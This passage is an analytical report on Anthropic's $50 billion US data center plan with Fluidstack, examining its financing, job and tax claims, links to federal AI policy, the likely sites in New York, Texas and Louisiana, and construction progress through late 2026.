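# Anthropic's $50 billion US data center plan with Fluidstack in Texas and New York

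## What did Anthropic announce, and how did it get its computing before?

On 12 November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that it would invest $50 billion in US data centers and build them with Fluidstack, a little-known infrastructure company. The first sites would be in Texas and New York, with "more sites to come", and would open during 2026.

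The facilities would be custom built for Anthropic's workloads, broadly training new models and running finished ones for customers (inference). Anthropic justified the plan's scale mainly by demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. It also wanted to keep its research at the frontier. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its "exceptional agility" and the speed at which it could deliver gigawatts of power. Anthropic also estimated that the project would create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs, and linked it to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy document of July 2025.

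### Data centers, leases and neoclouds

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers with the power and cooling they need. Developers usually give its size in megawatts (MW) of electricity; a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, matters most for AI because it limits how many chips a campus can run. If a campus draws 130 MW from the grid and 30 MW goes to cooling and losses, it has 100 MW of IT power.

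Under a colocation lease, a company rents powered and cooled space in someone else's data center and installs its own chips there. Fluidstack signed three such leases in August 2025 with TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that was moving into AI. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised Fluidstack, gives the terms as ten years, more than 360 MW and about $6.7 billion. That is a little under $1.9 million per megawatt per year, excluding chips. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of the lease obligations, promising to pay if Fluidstack could not.

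Fluidstack was a neocloud, one of the newer, specialised companies that build or rent out AI computing capacity. People in the industry distinguish neoclouds from "hyperscalers", the giant general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A neocloud can lease space from one company, fill it with chips and rent the computing capacity to another.

### Fluidstack in November 2025

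Gary Wu and César Maklary founded Fluidstack at Oxford in 2017. Mike McDonald, its vice president of product, described its early years in ITPro's *Is the future of business AI specialized services?*. The founders, then students, could not get enough GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models), so they set up a marketplace for other people's capacity. They tried it on gaming and scientific computing. They later resold capacity from smaller cloud providers and former crypto miners, making it usable for AI researchers who did not know how to run bare hardware. Some customers then asked for private clusters in colocation space. Fluidstack put 160 servers into a data center in Iceland for the French AI company Mistral.

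Fluidstack grew fast from a very low base. According to its own timeline, it had 10,000 GPUs online by January 2023 and 70,000 by June 2024. Its revenue rose from $1.8 million in 2022 to $66.2 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026). The Anthropic plan was therefore worth about 750 times Fluidstack's revenue in its last full year. Fluidstack had one other project of comparable ambition, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France for which it had announced a €10 billion commitment in February 2025. According to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), Fluidstack dropped the project in March 2026, while it was still a proposal, to concentrate on the United States.

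Fluidstack also had little capital of its own. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) cites Forbes for about $25 million in funding and The Information for a credit line of more than $10 billion. The Next Web also lists a $200 million "Series A" in February 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the $830 million round that Fluidstack itself presented as its Series A in July 2026, covered in SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026), so the $25 million figure looks more likely for November 2025.

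Yet Fluidstack leased more US data center capacity in the third quarter than any company except Oracle and Google, according to a ranking by the investment bank TD Cowen cited in *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers* (O'Brien, 2025). Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all ranked lower. Google's backing probably explains much of this. *Fluidstack Seeks $700M at $7B Valuation as AI Data Center Boom Accelerates* (The Energy Mag, 2025) describes leases worth billions of dollars with the bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Cipher, and Google backed Fluidstack's debts in both cases.

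Sources also disagreed about where Fluidstack was based. Bloomberg placed it in the UK, O'Brien placed it in London, and the AFP report in IndustryWeek's *AI Startup Anthropic Announces $50 Billion Data Center Investment* (2025) called it a "British venture". Fluidstack (2025) described itself as "New York Headquartered" in its own release the same day. The reporters had the better case, because Fluidstack (2025) did not announce that it was moving its global headquarters to an office in Midtown Manhattan until 4 December, three weeks later. Endole's *Fluidstack Ltd*, a company-data page, still listed the British legal entity at an address on Old Bailey, London, in early 2026.

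### Renting from Amazon and Google

Before the Fluidstack deal Anthropic got its large clusters through cloud companies, and it had just expanded its arrangements with two of them.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic since the start of 2024 and was its main computing supplier. In late October 2025, Amazon brought Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips, into full use. The cluster's main campus, in Indiana, cost $11 billion and had seven buildings then, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that the cluster stretched across Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi and needed roughly a gigawatt of power. Most of the chips ran inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when customers came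 back.

Accounts of the chip count differ. Albergotti reported that Claude was already running on a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon, in the body of its own article, expected Claude to reach that number by the end of the year, and SiliconANGLE gave the same timetable for the Indiana campus. Half a million in October is the safer figure for Rainier itself. Amazon built the data centers, designed the chips and ran the cluster as part of EC2, its service for renting computers to customers.

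The Google agreement came on 23 October, less than three weeks before the Fluidstack announcement. It gave Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, though neither company gave a schedule for reaching that number. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) published the same figures. Anthropic was renting this capacity too. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* stresses that Anthropic would work entirely inside Google's cloud, with Google in effect setting aside part of its future TPU capacity for one customer.

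Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the November plan the first major data center build-out that Anthropic had "taken on directly", rather than through partners such as Amazon and Google. Amazon had decided what to build in Indiana and then rented it out, whereas Anthropic would choose the developer in Texas and New York and have the buildings designed around its own needs. Anthropic also announced the $50 billion commitment in its own name.

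Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership* went further than Anthropic had, saying the company was "building its own AI data centers". Anthropic wrote of an "investment" and of building "with Fluidstack", but never used the word "own". Fluidstack announced a "computing infrastructure deal with Anthropic", which could equally describe a deal with a customer or an owner.

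### What Anthropic left open

For a commitment of this size the announcement contains very little that an outsider could check. Anthropic did not disclose:

- The exact sites. O'Brien pointed out that TeraWulf had already revealed Google-backed projects with Fluidstack in both Texas and New York, the latter on the shore of Lake Ontario. TeraWulf declined to comment.
- The capacity in megawatts. The only hint was the remark about "gigawatts", and neither company specified whether that meant IT power or the whole draw from the grid.
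- The chips. SiliconANGLE guessed at Nvidia, because Fluidstack's website offered Nvidia clusters. Given the TPU agreement and Google's support for Fluidstack's leases, Google's chips were at least as good a guess.
- The source of the electricity.
- The period over which it would spend the $50 billion. "Throughout 2026" applied to the opening of sites and not to the money. Eight months later SiliconANGLE could still put it no more precisely than "over the next few years".
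- Who would own the buildings. This turned out to be a real question: by August 2026 Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, was reporting on further sites that outside investors would own and fund while Anthropic paid rent.
- How anyone would finance them.

The last omission stood out most at the time. Anthropic was unprofitable, and its pledge was about one and a half times the $33.7 billion that SiliconANGLE estimated it had ever raised from investors. Its revenue was growing very quickly but was still small by comparison. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fluidstack had far less. The two companies could not have paid $50 billion with the money they had, so most of it would have to come from new investors, lenders, future sales or other companies.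 SiliconANGLE thought Anthropic might raise additional funding or debt. Anthropic's only comment was a closing promise to pursue "cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches". In hindsight, this seems like a hint that it did not plan to put up all the capital itself, though few readers appear to have taken it that way in November.

What the $50 billion covered was also unclear. In the same 2026 statement, Anthropic described a new computing agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom as a "major expansion" of the November commitment. If that agreement can expand the commitment, then the commitment always covered more than Fluidstack's buildings, and it is hard to say what would count as meeting it.

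### First reactions

Most analysts took the plan as a bid for independence from the cloud companies. Jack Gold, of the consultancy J. Gold Associates, said in Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* that the main motive was control over costs, computing supply and system design. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI, which was building its own Stargate data centers, were hedging against the hyperscalers. He also expected both companies to find it easier to keep model development confidential and know where their data was, and to gain some political credit with the Trump administration for investing in the United States.

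Sid Nag of the research firm Tekonyx argued that general-purpose cloud services might be too expensive or poorly suited for frontier models, and that a developer with its own facilities could keep serving customers when computing was scarce. Anthropic would take on an upfront risk in exchange for a possibly lower cost per model and per query later. Nag expected cloud companies to suffer if this worked, with possible "margin pressure or disintermediation", meaning lower profits on sales to AI developers or the loss of those customers.

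Holger Mueller at Constellation Research was less sure that it was a good trade. Anthropic already ran Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and Mueller asked what that flexibility cost and how much portability Anthropic really needed. O'Brien mentioned the announcement alongside Microsoft's new data center in Atlanta, unveiled the same day, and OpenAI's infrastructure obligations of more than $1 trillion. O'Brien also noted that investors feared a bubble in spending by AI companies that did not yet make money.

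Nag's argument depends on Anthropic paying the upfront cost, and nobody outside the two companies knew in November whether it would. The idea that Anthropic was breaking with the cloud companies also fit poorly with the available facts. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reaffirmed Amazon as its "primary training partner and cloud provider" and placed its largest TPU order ever with Google. Google was already guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent. Within a month it was also discussing an investment in Fluidstack, according to Bloomberg's *Data Center Startup Fluidstack in Talks for $7 Billion Valuation* (2025).

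## Do the jobs figures and the link to federal AI policy hold up?

The figures of about 800 permanent and 2,400 construction jobs are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic did not explain its method, split the jobs between Texas and New York, or say how long the construction work would last, so "2,400 construction jobs" could mean 2,400 people for three months or for three years. It also did not say whether the figures include suppliers' staff or only people on site. Fluidstack said in its own release that the permanent jobs would have an average salary of nearly $144,000.

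### $62.5 million per job

The $50 billion investment comes to $62.5 million for each of the 800 permanent jobs. At Fluidstack's average salary, those 800 people would together earn about $115 million a year, or 0.2% of the investment.

The cost per job is this high mainly because most of the money in an AI data center buys chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". A finished campus needs technicians, electricians and guards, but it does not need more of them when chips cost more. If chip prices doubled, the cost per job would nearly double while the number of jobs stayed the same.

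Spending per job is much lower in a proposal by TeraWulf, Fluidstack's landlord, whose budget probably excludes chips. TeraWulf wanted to spend nearly $500 million on a former power plant at Lansing, New York, and a supporter put the number of permanent jobs at more than 100 in a letter in Tompkins Weekly's *From smoke to silicon*. That is at most $5 million per job, a twelfth of Anthropic's ratio.

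Cost per job is therefore a poor measure of the total economic effect. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil and elsewhere, argues that a fair assessment should count the jobs the infrastructure makes possible as well as those on site. That approach is reasonable for a national economy but less useful for a town, since most businesses that use Claude are elsewhere.

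Economists usually estimate the wider effect with an input–output model, which traces spending from one industry to the next. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the three parts of such an estimate:

- Direct jobs, in building and running the site.
- Indirect jobs, at its suppliers.
- Induced jobs, which arise when all these workers spend their wages.

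A "Type I" multiplier scales up direct jobs to include indirect ones, and a "Type II" multiplier also includes induced jobs. The results are gross figures, so if an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the model counts the new job without subtracting the old one.

Job estimates can vary widely with the method used. *Data Centers* cites a July 2026 input–output study that Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned from FGV Projetos, a Brazilian consultancy. It estimates that a 100 MW AI data center would cost about R$25 billion (very roughly $4–5 billion), generate 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and deployment, and sustain 1,860 permanent positions, or nearly 19 per megawatt. Data Center Map's *Lake Mariner Data* lists over 200 local jobs at Lake Mariner, the TeraWulf campus in New York that O'Brien connected with Anthropic's plan. The campus will eventually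 draw more than 500 MW, which works out to about 0.4 jobs per megawatt.

These numbers allow a crude check on Anthropic's figure of 800 jobs. At the Brazilian cost per megawatt, $50 billion would pay for 1 to 1.25 gigawatts, which would employ 400 to 500 people at Lake Mariner's staffing rate. Anthropic's figure is higher, but several separate sites need more staff than one large one, so 800 looks like a slightly generous count of people on site rather than a number inflated with multipliers.

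Fluidstack's promised average salary is harder to reconcile with the Tompkins Weekly letter, which gives an average of $74,000 at TeraWulf's Niagara campus, about half as much. AI clusters may need better-paid engineers than a campus that began as a bitcoin mine, but Fluidstack did not say which occupations its average covers.

### Research on local employment

Good evidence on how data centers affect local employment is recent and still unsettled. Hicks reviewed the literature in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* and found descriptive work and input–output estimates, but almost no published attempts to measure cause and effect. Measuring it is difficult because developers often choose places that are already growing, so a simple comparison would credit the data center with growth that would have happened anyway.

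Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to get around this with a "shift-share" design for US counties. They predicted each county's data center growth from a long-standing local trait, such as how close the county was to long-haul fiber-optic nodes, and from the growth of data center revenue abroad. A recent local boom could not have caused either one. When predicted growth was higher, employment and the number of businesses rose and stayed up, while the effect on construction was strongest early on. House prices also rose, and electricity prices rose later.

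A data center's effect on jobs seems to depend heavily on its location. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports a 4% rise in employment in urban areas and hardly any effect in rural ones. Georgia Tech attributes the gap to economic density, because cities already have the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that a data center hires, so more of the spending stays nearby. Niagara County is part of the Buffalo metropolitan area and would count as urban in a county-level study, but Lake Mariner is in a rural corner of the county, so much of the benefit could go to Buffalo.

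Neither result establishes what effects the Anthropic sites will have. Most existing data centers are smaller than an AI campus and have cheaper equipment, so Anthropic's could have much smaller effects per dollar. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright also revised their findings on employment, wages and home prices after expanding their sample, according to the editor's note on Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*.

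### Tax relief at Lake Mariner

The case for these projects is strongest in places that have lost an industry. Lake Mariner stands on the site of a closed coal plant, and Data Center Map says TeraWulf retrains and employs workers who lost jobs in New York's move away from fossil fuels. In Lansing, where the preliminary town budget projected a tax increase of more than 20%, the Tompkins Weekly letter promised work for about 500 union construction workers. Kevin Schuler, a Niagara County spokesman, said in Government Technology's *Dial-Up Era Tax Break Could Cost New York on Data Centers* that there was little opposition to reusing a coal plant this way. However, *Debate intensifies over proposed TeraWulf data center in Lansing* (2025) mentions complaints from Lake Mariner's neighbours about round-the-clock noise and broken promises.

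The case against the project concerns the tax revenue the public gives up. In 2000, New York exempted "internet data centers" from sales tax, with dot-com companies in mind. The state estimated the cost at $9 million a year then and $12 million in 2026. In February 2026, a lawyer for TeraWulf told Niagara County that the exemption covered the equipment for Lake Mariner's expansion, regardless of the facility's scale. The county legislature voted unanimously to hire a law firm to investigate, and authorised it to sue if TeraWulf had improperly withheld tax.

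Government Technology reports that TeraWulf had sold $3.2 billion in bonds to pay for "a portion" of the expansion. If all of that went on taxable equipment, the county would lose $128 million from its 4% sales tax, more than the roughly $100 million the tax brings in each year. The state's 4% would double the loss to $256 million. That is $1.28 million for each of the 200 permanent jobs, or about 17 years of the average salary in the Tompkins Weekly letter. The loss would be smaller because some of the bond money will pay for labour and other untaxed items, but the tenants' chips could raise it a lot.

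These figures represent a loss only if TeraWulf would have built anyway. Opponents of the exemptions think developers usually would, according to *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026), which found more than a dozen states curtailing or rewriting them. TeraWulf's expansion was already under way when its letter reached the county, which fits that view but does not prove it, since TeraWulf may have counted on the exemption from the start. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later paused a large part of the state's data center construction and pushed to repeal the exemption, according to *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State's Leverage With Developers*, a note from the investment firm Galaxy.

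### The AI Action Plan

Anthropic claimed that its project would "help advance the goals" of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's section on infrastructure, its second "pillar", consists of recommendations to federal agencies.

The plan recommends new exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), so that routine data center projects can skip a full federal environmental review. It also proposes wider use of FAST-41, a process for coordinating federal permits for large projects, and raises the possibility of a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. It recommends that agencies with a lot of land find sites for data centers and their power plants.

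The plan calls for keeping existing power plants from closing too early, using backup generators when demand peaks, upgrading transmission lines, and connecting reliable new power sources to the grid faster, including geothermal and nuclear. It also calls for large users to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. The Labor and Commerce departments would identify the occupations with the greatest worker shortages, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and expand apprenticeships and training that employers help design.

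President Trump signed an executive order on permits the same day, 23 July 2025. The order covers data centers that need more than 100 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also opens federal land, including military installations, to these data centers, according to the American Public Power Association.

Large campuses like Anthropic's could therefore qualify for federal help. In announcing their project, Anthropic and Fluidstack described aims they share with the Action Plan, but neither mentioned any federal money, land or permit. The Action Plan's infrastructure pillar does not name any company's project. NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, so a private campus on private land may never need the new exclusions. TeraWulf opened Lake Mariner in 2022 and leased space there to Fluidstack within weeks of the Action Plan's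 publication, which is too soon for the Action Plan to have had much influence.

### Anthropic and the administration

Anthropic had a political reason to stress those aims. It had welcomed much of the Action Plan in July 2025, but had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported California's AI safety law. In October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on 21 October, emphasising agreement with the administration and citing the company's praise for the Action Plan. Anthropic announced the data center plan three weeks later.

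In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had ruled a parallel one unconstitutional in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) recounts the dispute in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

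### The promise on electricity prices

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover consumer electricity price increases caused by its data centers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) confirms the date. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* describes two ways a data center can raise other people's bills. A utility may have to build new lines or substations to connect it, and the extra demand can push up the market price of power.

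Anthropic committed to paying 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly charges on its electricity bills. It also said it would work to bring new power generation online to match its needs. Where that generation was not yet running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on prices. It was investing in systems that cut its data centers' power use at peak times.

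The cost of grid upgrades is fairly easy to measure because a utility can total what it spent. The effect of the data center's demand on prices is much harder to measure because it requires modeling what prices would have been without the data center. Anthropic did not specify a model, a baseline, a period or who would receive the money. The period matters because Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices rise later than employment, so a short assessment could miss most of the effect.

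The promise is also weaker for some of Anthropic's computing capacity. It applies directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own workloads, which should include the Fluidstack sites. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. This leased capacity probably includes much of what it rents from cloud companies.

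Critics mostly complained about the lack of detail. Calma noted in The Verge that Anthropic had not described any agreements with energy companies. Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan short on details. In *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, Plautz (2026) compared the plan to a pledge the White House was discussing with large technology companies.

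Seven companies accepted that pledge on 4 March, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026). The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists the seven, and Anthropic is not among them. By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, but the pledge was still nonbinding. In *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, Boak and Daly (2026) thought it was unclear whether consumers would save anything.

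Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argued that the White House pledge "does nothing to help consumers", because states and their utility commissions control electricity markets and rates. Part of this objection applies to Anthropic too, because it can volunteer to pay a utility more, but state regulators would normally have to approve the rates that pass the benefit on to households. Anthropic mentioned the commitment again in its S-1, which informs investors of the cost but does not give households a contract they could enforce.

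## Where are the data centers, and what was running by late 2026?

Anthropic named the two states but gave no addresses, so outsiders have had to work out the sites from Fluidstack's contracts. When Anthropic announced the plan, Fluidstack had deals for one campus in New York and two in Texas that fit the description. A fourth site, in Louisiana, followed in December 2025, and Anthropic publicly confirmed its involvement in that one.

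### Which sites are Anthropic's?

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in Barker, where Fluidstack leases three new buildings, is the best match for the New York site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers, lists the user as "Anthropic (likely)" in *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), based on Anthropic's announcement and a report that Fluidstack would install Google's TPUs there. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Fluidstack, calls the link speculative but also quotes press reports that Anthropic was installing TPUs in the data centers it was building with Fluidstack.

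TeraWulf names only Fluidstack as the tenant at Lake Mariner. This is weak evidence against Anthropic using the site, because Fluidstack signed the lease. TeraWulf named Anthropic immediately when Anthropic leased a different campus directly from it, in Kentucky in July 2026. Lake Mariner still seems likely to be one of the sites in Anthropic's plan.

The Texas sites are harder to identify. Abernathy, near Lubbock, began as a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack, with 168 MW of IT power and room to expand. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) calls it "possible" that Anthropic will use the site, but this is speculation based only on Fluidstack's involvement and the Texas location.

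Barber Lake, in Colorado City, belongs to the bitcoin miner Cipher. Blockworks' *Cipher Mining inks $3B AI hosting deal with Fluidstack* gives its original size as 168 MW, and Cipher added 39 MW eight days after Anthropic's announcement (Cipher Digital, 2025). The evidence linking the site to Anthropic became slightly stronger in November 2026. According to a Chinese account of Cipher's earnings call, 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Tyler Page said the most valuable part of a revised lease was a direct relationship with a leading global AI lab. Page did not name the lab, and the description fits some of Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, so the link is still speculative.

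Only River Bend, in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, has a confirmed link. The energy infrastructure company Hut 8 is building it in partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack. ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal* describes a first stage with 245 MW of IT power, a possible 1,000 MW more at the site, and up to 1,050 MW at other Hut 8 sites.

| Site | Location | IT power | Link to Anthropic |
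|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Fluidstack's three buildings) | Barker, New York | 378 MW | Likely |
| Abernathy | Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | Speculative |
| Barber Lake | Colorado City, Texas | 207 MW | Speculative |
| River Bend, first stage | West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana | 245 MW | Confirmed |

### How Epoch AI estimates power and computing

Most of the public information about progress at Lake Mariner comes from TeraWulf, which has an interest in appearing to be on schedule. Epoch offers a partly independent check. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers buy satellite images and look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They then estimate IT power from the cooling equipment:

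IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model of hundreds of commercial products estimates the capacity per unit from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies.

Epoch estimates a data center's computing capacity from its IT power. It infers which chips the operator is likely to have, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. At Lake Mariner, Epoch assumes the chips are Google's seventh-generation TPUs, which need roughly 1.7 kilowatts each, so the first building's 42 MW is enough for about 25,100 of them. Each TPU can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an Nvidia H100, so Epoch rates the building at 59,000 H100-equivalents.

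Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates for Lake Mariner are probably closer, because they match TeraWulf's own figures of 42 MW for the first building and 168 MW for each of the other two. So the images are more useful for checking dates than sizes. The computing estimates are less certain, because they would change if the chips were not TPUs.

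### Lake Mariner

TeraWulf calls the three Fluidstack buildings CB-3, CB-4 and CB-5. According to Epoch, land clearing for CB-3 began on 11 June 2025, two months before Fluidstack signed its lease and five months before Anthropic's announcement. By 2 March 2026, CB-3 appeared to have a complete shell and its cooling equipment. CB-4's shell was unfinished, although 17 cooling units were already on the roof, and CB-5 had only a foundation.

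TeraWulf said in February it expected to power up CB-3 by mid-May. A drone video commissioned by Epoch showed several cooling units running on 8 May, and Epoch listed the building as operational by the end of the month.

TeraWulf's results suggest that Epoch counted the full 42 MW a few weeks early. TeraWulf had 81 MW earning rent across the campus on 30 June, and 102 MW in early July after it finished delivering CB-3 (TeraWulf, 2026). About 60 MW of each total is in other buildings, which TeraWulf leases to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. That leaves about 21 MW for Fluidstack at the end of June, or half of CB-3, and 42 MW in July. The 102 MW that TeraWulf reports as "online" is therefore more than twice what Anthropic could have been using.

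A building can also earn rent while its computers are idle. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026) notes that drone video from 8 May showed no fans moving at one of Core42's buildings, though TeraWulf had described part of it as operational in February.

Epoch's latest satellite image, from late July, shows CB-4 mostly complete, with its backup generators still being installed. CB-5 had a finished shell, some of its rooftop coolers and no visible generators. In August, Epoch projected that CB-4 would be running by 31 October, bringing the total to 210 MW and 293,000 H100-equivalents. It expected CB-5 to follow by 31 March 2027, raising the total to 378 MW and 527,000 H100-equivalents. That was three months later than TeraWulf's February forecast for CB-5, which Epoch thought was optimistic given the pace of work on CB-4 and at comparable projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene,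 Texas. In its August results, TeraWulf itself expected deliveries at CB-5 to start in early 2027.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a change log, lists an increase at Lake Mariner from 42 to 210 MW on 31 October. This probably doesn't confirm that CB-4 was running, because Epoch generates the log automatically from its dataset, and the date, power, computing capacity and cost are exactly those it projected in August. Most likely the entry was added when the projected date arrived, without anyone at Epoch having seen CB-4 running.

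TeraWulf reported less progress over the same period. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that all 336 MW of CB-4 and CB-5 were still under construction on 30 September. On the November earnings call, chief technology officer Nazar Khan said that two of CB-4's four halls had the tenant's equipment installed and powered, according to Griffin's *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). He expected those two halls to enter commercial operation and start earning rent shortly, and the other two to come online before the end of the year.

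If the four halls are the same size, 84 MW of CB-4 had power at that point. Adding CB-3 brings the total to 126 MW, well short of Epoch's 210 MW. But TeraWulf now expected to finish CB-5 by the end of March 2027, as Epoch had predicted.

Lake Mariner has stayed close to its original schedule. The August 2025 lease set targets of about 40 MW in the first half of 2026 and 200 MW by the end of the year (Oladimeji, *TeraWulf to Lease New York Site to Fluidstack*, 2025). TeraWulf missed the first target by a few days and could still meet the second. New York's restrictions on data center construction do not seem to have interfered. TeraWulf said in August that the governor's executive order would not disrupt its timeline (The Block, *TeraWulf's HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*, 2026).

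### Texas and Louisiana

Cipher originally expected to complete Barber Lake by September 2026, but by November it planned to hand over the data halls in stages between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026) confirms that deliveries were not due to start before the fourth quarter. Cipher did report its first rent from AI computing in the third quarter, but NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) shows that it came from Black Pearl, a different campus.

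Design changes probably explain part of the delay. 金融界 reports that the tenant's changing requirements led to about $409 million in change orders at Barber Lake. Page said Cipher and its early tenants were willing to sign leases before settling the designs because they prioritized speed. Cipher now tries to complete 30% to 60% of the design before signing, so that late changes are less likely to delay construction.

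It is unclear whether anything was running at Abernathy. Lockwood gives a target of the second half of 2026. TeraWulf's August results covered the planned sale of its stake to Fluidstack but not construction progress, and in November its executives focused on New York and Kentucky. The sale also removed the most regular source of information about the site, because Fluidstack is private and does not have to publish quarterly progress reports.

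River Bend was never going to help with the 2026 target. Lockwood dates its first data hall to the second quarter of 2027.

### How much capacity would $50 billion buy?

Epoch projects that Lake Mariner will cost $14.3 billion for 378 MW, or about $38 million per MW, including chips. At that rate:

$50 billion ÷ $38 million per MW ≈ 1,300 MW, or 1.3 gigawatts

The four sites total 998 MW and would cost about $38 billion. The New York and Texas sites account for 753 MW and about $29 billion of that. Even if all four sites serve Anthropic, about a quarter of the $50 billion would be left for other locations.

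The $38 million per MW is a general assumption, not a measurement of Lake Mariner. Epoch uses the same rate for every data center, with $26 million for servers and networking and $12 million for land, buildings and utility works. For the second part, TeraWulf expects to pay about $8.9 million per MW at Lake Mariner, and Cipher expects to pay about $13 million at Barber Lake. Using their figures instead of Epoch's gives a range of roughly 1,280 to 1,430 MW, so construction costs make little difference. Chip prices matter more. If servers and networking cost a quarter more or less than Epoch assumes, the range widens to about 1,100 to 1,600 MW.

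All this assumes that the $50 billion includes chips, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If it covered only land and buildings, it would pay for more than 4,000 MW at Epoch's rate, about four times the combined capacity of the four sites. Hut 8's possible expansions would account for some of the difference, but $50 billion still fits the known sites much better if it includes chips.

When Anthropic announced the plan, Fluidstack already had deals for 714 MW of this capacity, a little over half of what $50 billion would buy: all 378 MW at Lake Mariner, the 168 MW at Abernathy and the first 168 MW at Barber Lake. On its November 2025 earnings call, TeraWulf described the Abernathy deal as two weeks old and put the site's potential at 600 MW (AllMind, *Q3 2025 TeraWulf Inc Earnings Call*, 2025). By then, the company had also raised more than $5 billion in long-term financing (TeraWulf, 2025).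 Only River Bend and the last 39 MW at Barber Lake came after Anthropic's announcement.

Half of the investment did not necessarily predate Anthropic's plan. At Epoch's rates, 714 MW would cost about $8.6 billion for land and construction and $18.6 billion for servers and networking, and Fluidstack's first building did not open until the following year. Anthropic may also have been the customer Fluidstack had in mind when it signed the leases. But TeraWulf was clearing land at Lake Mariner before either Fluidstack or Anthropic had signed. If these are the right sites, the first phase of the plan mostly put Anthropic's computers into buildings that other companies had already decided to build.

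### Did the sites come online "throughout 2026"?

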